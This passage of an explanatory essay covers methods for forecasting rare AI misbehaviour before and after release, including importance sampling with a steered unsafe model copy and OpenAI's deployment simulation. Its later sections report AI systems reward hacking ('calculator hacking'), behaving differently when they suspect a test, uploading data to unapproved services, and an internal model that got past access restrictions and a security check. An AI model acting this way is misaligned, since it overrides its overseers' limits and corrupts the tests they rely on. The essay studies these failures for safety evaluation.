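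Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, including much smaller tests, forecasts of the riskiest query's elicitation probability were that close 72% of the time. The rest could be far off, since the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can falsely reassure developers.

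A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten can still narrow the range of outcomes that a clean test leaves open. In the running example, a million tests without a failure are consistent with anything from zero to 3,000 failures in the billion. A forecast of 100 failures with that accuracy would narrow the range to between 10 and 1,000, so the developer would have reason to expect some failures.

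In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues also sampled up to 500 whole answers per query and checked them for key words. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability were still accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 on average. In another experiment, they gave Claude 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the probability that Claude would choose the bad option were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does when it has more freedom.

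The method has weaknesses even when the queries do not change. It fits a line through ten points, so moving one of them shifts the line a good deal. And if the most dangerous queries are of some unusual type, say in a language that nobody included, a test of 1,000 may contain none of them, and you could not tell from the top ten scores that they exist. The researchers extrapolated by at most about a thousandfold and checked no forecast beyond 500,000 queries. Going from a million conversations to a billion is also a thousandfold increase, but nobody has compared the forecasts with actual results at those volumes. The researchers think the line should continue that far, and they may be right.

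### Sampling from an unsafe copy

A tester who measures an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by brute force has to generate tens of thousands of answers to see a few harmful ones. Yet queries that only rarely produce a harmful answer are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five fairly small, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, written without any tricks for getting around the models' safeguards. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

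To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they used importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. The tester draws answers from a different model that misbehaves often, then corrects for having done so. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to write it:

estimated probability = average of [h × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model)]

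Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model has a 1 in 10 million chance of writing a certain harmful answer, and the unsafe model has a 1 in 10 chance. Out of 1,000 answers from the unsafe model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts for (1/10 million) / (1/10), or one millionth, so the average over all 1,000 answers is 100 × one millionth / 1,000, or 1 in 10 million. The tester gets the right rate from 1,000 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 10 million to see the answer once.

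The correction works well only if the unsafe model misbehaves in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues therefore made the unsafe model from the original. They recorded the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, took the average difference, and added it to the model's activity while it was writing, which pushed it towards harmful answers. They then made the result more like the original, either by blending the two models' word choices or by having the unsafe model begin the answer and the original model finish it. An automatic search chose the settings expected to give the steadiest estimates.

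In practice, the technique matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a much smaller reduction than in the idealised example. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The technique also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and it helped most where those were rarest.

The comparison with brute force can't confirm the lowest published estimates. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean answers only show that a probability is below about 3 in 10,000, and some of the estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. If the original model had a rare way of misbehaving that the unsafe copy almost never showed, the estimate would probably be too low, and the sample wouldn't reveal the mistake.

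### What rewording does to the estimate

The same technique showed that rewording a request often changes the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and without trying to trick the model being tested. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for the "leading method" of encouraging "xenophobic stances", it was 28%.

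A developer who tested only the original wording would have concluded, correctly, that it almost never fails, and would have learned almost nothing about the request. For this reason the researchers also estimated the risk from queries they had not tested. If F is the fraction of queries whose harm probability is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is:

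1 − Fⁿ

This is the at-least-one formula again, with a dangerous query in place of a failed conversation. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and their predictions for the other 70% were close. This was a fairly easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The result is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests, but weaker evidence about new requests.

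The technique also requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies rarely give outsiders for their leading products. It relies on another AI model to decide which answers are harmful, and that model makes mistakes. The researchers tested the technique only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend it to long conversations and to models that do reason at length, but have not yet tried this.

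### When users adapt

Both methods, like the rule of three, assume that later queries will come from the same mix as the test queries. In the running example, the failure rate of 1 in 10 million might arise because 1 conversation in 10,000 uses a wording that fails 1 time in 1,000. If somebody posts that wording online and it spreads until 1 conversation in 100 uses it, the overall failure rate rises to 1 in 100,000, and the billion conversations produce 10,000 harmful answers instead of 100. That is more than three times the upper bound from the clean test, even though the model hasn't changed and the developer's arithmetic was correct.

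People who want harmful answers have a reason to try many wordings and share the ones that work. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adjust to the model's replies, and they list adaptive attackers and new kinds of use as open problems. Honest users can also expose failures that tests missed when they start using a chatbot for something new, such as asking about their marriage when they used to ask about spreadsheets.

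Developers can reduce the problem by testing on real conversations from an earlier release, and by repeating the forecast as new queries come in. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning of how close the model is to some bad behaviour. This would work better against a gradual change than against a trick that spreads overnight. Developers can also search deliberately for queries that make the model fail, but Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too contrived to happen in real use and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

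With both methods, someone must also define the behaviour before measuring it, either as a harmful sentence or as instructions to a judge. Neither would have caught OpenAI's sycophantic update unless someone had first thought to measure sycophancy, even though that failure was common enough for ordinary sampling to find.

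## Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

A developer can look for misbehaviour that nobody has thought to measure by reading a new model's answers to ordinary requests, but before release the model has no users to make them. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, uses requests that people made to an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested it on four models in the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This is probably the most direct test yet of the adoption-first claim, because they forecast how often a model would misbehave and then checked the forecasts against its conversations with the public.

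### How the simulation works

The researchers randomly sample recent conversations with the earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Suppose a user asked for a comparison of two laptops and then asked which one has the better battery. The new model receives the conversation through the battery question, including the earlier model's comparison, and answers that question.

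An automated audit then searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list of known kinds and write instructions for an AI grader to recognise each kind. They then stop changing the instructions and count the replies the grader flags. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000 for making up a tool's output, they forecast about the same rate after the model's public release.

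After the model is released, the researchers run the same grader on its real conversations. They check whether the audit missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether the rate of each known kind rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

This method estimates the per-use failure rate. To forecast expected harm, a developer also needs estimates of the severity of failures and the number of uses, which have to come from other sources.

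The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. The sample includes long conversations, but the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the new model tended to lead people astray gradually, across 50 messages, the method could easily miss it.

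### The test on GPT-5 models

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to use temporary chats for sensitive questions, so the rates may not hold for all ChatGPT conversations.

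Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hate speech and help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as a model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One was a set of tests that OpenAI already used, built from difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests covered nine of the 20 categories. The other was to assume that a new model would misbehave at the same rate as the previous one.

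The simulation usually predicted correctly whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the categories that the difficult prompts also covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

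The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts is probably smaller than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content. Every model passed every prompt in that category, so the tests couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall. Without that category, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven times out of ten. The percentages also cover only large changes, and a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the difficult prompts 16 times.

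The 60 forecasts of the rates themselves (20 categories for each of three releases) had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the step from 1 to 10 failures per 100,000 counts as much as the step from 10 to 100, so a high correlation means that the forecasts separated common misbehaviours from rare ones. The previous model's rates would probably do that too. The typical error is more useful. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

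### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they filed their predictions and scoring method on 6 March 2026, before the model was released. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

A selection of these forecasts includes some of the best and the worst:

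| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating things its own reasoning says are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
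| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of false reports about tools almost exactly. Its largest error was underestimating fake web searches by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To compare methods overall, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the penalty is:

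penalty = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

The penalty is largest when a forecast underestimates a misbehaviour that turns out to be common, because K is then large and ln p is very negative.

By this measure, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming the new model would have the same rates as the previous one. The simulation had a lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Its biggest improvement was in forecasting tool results, but it did worse by about the same amount on untrue statements. The fake web searches accounted for most of the remaining difference.

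The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When little has changed, a method with some error of its own will usually do worse than assuming no change. The simulation is useful for warning of large changes, but a developer can't tell in advance which of its warnings are real.

It beat the difficult prompts in 6 of the 9 shared categories, and the average difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected mistakes in the comparison data after seeing the results. The March predictions, the only ones they made entirely before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

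### Why some forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues use the term "calculator hacking" for the fake web searches, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had looked something up. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users ask the new model for different things. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own public conversations. Because these requests came from real use, any difference between the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour had to come from the simulation. To measure the effect of the change in requests, they also compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to openings from GPT-5.2's users.

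Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was in their software for generating replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

The worst forecasting mistakes in these releases were ones that engineers could fix, whereas the adoption-first claim would suggest that forecasts fail mainly because nobody knows what people will do with a new model. But the engineers needed data from real use to discover how bad the mistakes were. The models were also only months apart and did broadly the same job, so users had little reason to change their habits.

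Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. The researchers think that using only the latest conversations may improve forecasts, but they can't be sure because OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those months.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded once, detecting calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the model in which the behaviour first appeared. The researchers already knew about the behaviour, and it was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the audit would detect something subtler.

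After GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour that the simulation had missed. They assumed that their search would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A misbehaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption about the search is right, the simulation is therefore unlikely to have missed a misbehaviour that common.

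### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would with a real user. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, its developer will underestimate how much it will misbehave after release.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a task or conversation and asked whether the record came from a test or real use. The copy classed 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The tests included maths exams, coding tasks and scenarios designed to bring out deception. They were usually recognisable by their format, for example when the prompt asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from users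 who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The copy classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI, so it found them no more suspicious than real ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also had an AI monitor read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

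The monitor also flagged metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work, in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. On all of these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

The problem may grow as models improve. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's research blog that metagaming had increased during some of the training meant to make the company's models more capable. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), they also note that awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

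Even if a model rarely mentions testing on average, it could do so more often in the cases that matter most. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a reader asked which situations make a model mention testing, and whether these are also the situations that matter for safety. One reply gave tool errors and unexpected file changes as examples. Williams and colleagues observe that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so the two sets of situations may well overlap.

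### Simulating an agent's tools

Tools are a bigger problem when the model is a coding agent. In one task, it may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times. An old conversation contains only the results of the old model's actions, so it has no results for anything the new model does differently. Running the new model on live systems could cause the harm its developer is trying to forecast.

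Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses instead. They used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.5 as the new model and GPT-5.4 as the simulator. The simulator could consult the record of the original session and a database of past tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to network services, and it could run many of the agent's commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time.

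The study measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated one half the time. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved about as often in the simulation as in real tasks. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't check them against what GPT-5.5 later did.

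OpenAI has since used the method on more capable agents. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, a simulation indicated that the model overstepped its instructions much more often than GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, in about 1 in 400 employee tasks the model did something that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

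For the next flagship model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 employee tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Sol's rate was about 1 in 740, roughly half the earlier estimate, but the tasks were different and OpenAI had revised its list of misbehaviours. Comparing two models on the same tasks is therefore more reliable than using either one's absolute rate.

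Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The judge picked Astra's simulated sessions as the real ones 42.6% of the time, which made them a little easier to spot than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Those tasks may still include some in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

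OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation, and that more capable models are better at spotting these inconsistencies. The trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

It is unclear which way a model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts a forecast. The usual worry is that models behave better in tests than in real use, but OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute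 couldn't tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the exercises overstate the danger.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

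### What outsiders can check

OpenAI tested its own models, with its own graders, on conversations that nobody outside the company can read. No outside group appears to have replicated the results. The closest independent work is at the bank Nubank, where engineers simulate conversations with customer-service agents before customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve*, a 2026 paper about that system, reports that the simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting. Nubank uses the simulations to improve the agents rather than to predict failure rates, and still relies on results with real customers when it decides what to deploy.

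OpenAI's check has another weakness, even if it is done honestly, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the result. If the grader consistently fails to detect some kind of deception, the measured rate will be near zero both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. The study shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag, which is useful only to the extent that the grader is right.

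Graders can also raise false alarms. OpenAI suggested this might explain why its estimates for GPT-5.5 showed a rise in overconfident answers and in pretending to be human, and said it would investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi objected that a developer without time to investigate should assume the worst until it has done so.

Many of the graders depend on reading the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's is less likely than its predecessors' to contain incriminating information. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind deployment simulation, told Transformer that he was "deeply worried" by this trend and that there was currently no good substitute.

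Outsiders can run a version of the method with public conversations, such as the million chats from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer 100,000 of these chats. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. In 63.9% of cases, the estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%.

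That is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are two or three years old and about two thirds of them contain no more than two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen in real use. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

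WildChat was much less useful for predicting misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in other categories. The size of the gap is uncertain, because most of the misalignment categories are of this type and the figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6. But a weakness there is to be expected, since the chats are short and hardly use tools.

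Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Anthropic researchers had already ranked 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that invents conversations to bring out serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings may have agreed because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misbehaviour, or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults such as made-up facts.

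The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, given the bias that Goel and colleagues found. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge this risk. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also from OpenAI.

Outside experts may soon be able to check more. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 giving four organisations, including Apollo and METR, some access to its evaluation data and monitoring systems. He considers this a good start but less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. As a simple test, OpenAI could let one of these groups use its own grader on a sample of conversations from before and after a release.

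### What old conversations can't reveal

The strict adoption-first claim is hard to defend for common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues predicted the tripling of false reports about tools without using any of GPT-5.4's conversations. But they needed conversations with GPT-5.2, so a weaker version of the claim still holds. People had to adopt some earlier system before anyone could forecast the next one in this way. The WildChat results suggest that, at least for ordinary chat, the earlier system needn't be recent or from the same developer. A company with an entirely new kind of product would have no comparable conversations to replay.

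Forecasts of this kind still can't measure rare failures, for the same reasons that a test with no failures can't rule them out. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure just below that limit could still happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, much as in importance sampling, but they have not yet tried this for their forecasts.

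That correction wouldn't help with dangers that come from new abilities. People mostly ask a model for things they think it can do. If a new model can run a company's accounts by itself and the old one couldn't, the old conversations will contain few requests to do so, however many conversations a developer replays. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden jump in ability. Using the most recent conversations may reduce errors from ordinary changes in what people ask, but those conversations were still with the old model.

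## Learning about safety from limited use

In iterative deployment, a developer lets a few people use a more capable model first to learn what people will ask of it. Users will make requests that testers didn't think of. This exposes failures, which the developer can fix before letting more people in and turn into tests for the next model. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adjust. For example, schools can rethink homework when a chatbot can write a passable paragraph, before a later one can write a whole essay.

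The argument is strongest if the developer is going to release the model anyway. Any faults the laboratory missed will then appear eventually, and it is better that they appear among a thousand users than among 100 million.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to GPT-3, a model that generates text. The company started with a trial for a limited group and capped how much each customer could use the model. Miles Brundage and seven colleagues described the results in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022).

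OpenAI had prepared mainly for people using GPT-3 to produce political disinformation and malicious software. It caught hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. Its staff had not foreseen some of this misuse and had expected other kinds to be rarer.

As a safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs, because people in earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. Its staff came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater danger. More thorough testing of the model wouldn't have corrected OpenAI's mistake, because the mistake was about how people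 wanted to use it.

Academic tests were not much help in judging GPT-3's safety. Some measured a single narrow fault, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, although customers used GPT-3 to write text. OpenAI built its own measures and used them to filter the training data for later models.

GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that use reveals misuse researchers don't expect, but weaker evidence about how much harm the misuse did, because OpenAI could count only what it detected. OpenAI also admitted that its studies of the effect on society often raised more questions than they answered. Brundage and his colleagues noted that some models would benefit more than others from study before release, and they didn't recommend the same approach for every system.

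### The dispute over GPT-2

By 2025 OpenAI had built a general theory around this practice. Its statement on safety and alignment contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the intellectual work a person can, might arrive. If it comes in a sudden jump, today's systems are only rehearsals, and developers should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. If it comes gradually, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI now takes the gradual view, and cites its handling of GPT-2 as an example of the sudden-jump view. In 2019 it held back that model, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, because it feared malicious use.

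Brundage, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 and had since left OpenAI, objected to this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports his view that the GPT-2 release was already iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that none of the company's caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because he thought OpenAI's new account treated concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". He called this a very dangerous attitude towards advanced AI.

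Brundage seems to be right about the history of GPT-2's release. By Nolan's account, OpenAI first gave a few news outlets a demonstration, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. OpenAI also appears to have softened its wording. In an earlier version, quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and said only that it didn't release GPT-2. In the current version, it calls the caution "outsized" and says it "initially" didn't release the model.

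GPT-2 turned out to be harmless enough, but nobody knew that in 2019. thezvi argues that developers should release models in steps to find out whether they are harmful while they can still be switched off. He supports iterative deployment for present systems, provided that developers use what they learn to help decide when to stop. OpenAI's statement allows for this. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, or keep the model private and release technologies it had developed.

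Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each one changes little. OpenAI's case therefore relies on progress staying gradual.

### The comparison with jet engines

LeCun reached a similar policy by reasoning from engineering. He made his comparison with airliners in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. As LeCun summarised it, Yudkowsky feared that a superintelligent system with a slight flaw would take over the world once somebody switched it on. LeCun thought nobody would build such a system in one go, just as nobody would put a thousand passengers on an untested jet. He told TIME that engineers could give AI systems built-in objectives that they could not violate, though he admitted that there was not yet a good design for a superintelligent system.

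The comparison with aviation supports testing before adoption at least as much as it supports learning from customers. Engineers run a new jet engine on the ground, and test pilots fly the aircraft long before it carries paying passengers.

Passengers died in large numbers while the aviation industry learned. It could keep learning because each crash destroyed one aircraft and left the others to be inspected or grounded. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes aviation's later safety partly to standardised designs and technically competent operators. It also mentions that the industry carefully tracks failures that kill nobody, which lets engineers learn from near misses instead of waiting for a crash. AI developers can copy that practice, but only for failures that give some warning and stay about as contained as a plane crash.

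### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the most detailed recent case of learning from limited use. The company had built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company.

Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction on what they could reach from their computing environment. The new model often kept looking for a way around it. One internal evaluation was based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about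 an hour, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and published its entry there.

In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it evaded the check. It was open about this in its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught such behaviour. The company points out that tests for models that work on short tasks may miss what a model does over hours or days. Many of its safeguards also examined one action at a time, but actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved.

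OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them. It built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether the model should continue. It also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

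To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, much as in deployment simulation. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine. The severity of that case was low partly by luck, because the command timed out.

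OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it knew of no serious evasion of the safeguards in that time. It didn't publish the number of tasks in those weeks, so outsiders can't calculate the highest failure rate consistent with that record.

The case is good evidence for small, closely watched trials but not for wide adoption, because OpenAI found the failures without any customers. The length of time the model worked seems to have exposed them, and a long test can provide that too. The unauthorised GitHub entry happened during an evaluation, which counts against the strict adoption-first claim. If OpenAI had released the model to the public first, the same failures could have occurred on thousands of customers' computers before the new monitor existed.

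OpenAI is the only source for this account, and it has an interest in showing that its safeguards worked. But it acknowledges in a footnote that, although it quickly closed the GitHub entry, other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. One came from a rival's model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The closed entry contained only a useful training technique, but if it had contained a secret, closing it would not have made the information secret again. Internal use can therefore affect outsiders, as it did far more seriously when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test.

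### Trials before sale, monitoring afterwards

Medicine tests a new drug before learning from its wider use. Drug companies try it on volunteers, a regulator decides whether they may sell it, and monitoring continues after it goes on sale. Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, thinks AI companies skip the trials. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, he imagines a drug company announcing that it will address its drug's known safety problems through "gradual iterative deployment", so that people can get a feel for the drug as it improves. He argues that no one would take this seriously, and that AI companies should likewise have to test their products on informed volunteers before release.

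Drug trials miss many side effects that are rare or slow to appear. Most of the main trials behind American approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). By the rule of three, a side effect that affected none of 1,000 patients could still affect up to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 people if a million take the drug. A six-month trial also can't detect harm that takes two years to develop.

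In a 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. According to a summary by katheride in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog, 71 of them (32%) were later withdrawn for safety reasons, given a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or made the subject of an official safety communication. Half of the affected drugs had their first such event within 4.2 years of approval.

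Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons. Nearly all the other events were warnings or advice, which can make a drug safer to use while it stays on the market. The study covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it can't show how many dangerous ones the trials stopped. It supports monitoring drugs after release, but not as a replacement for trials.

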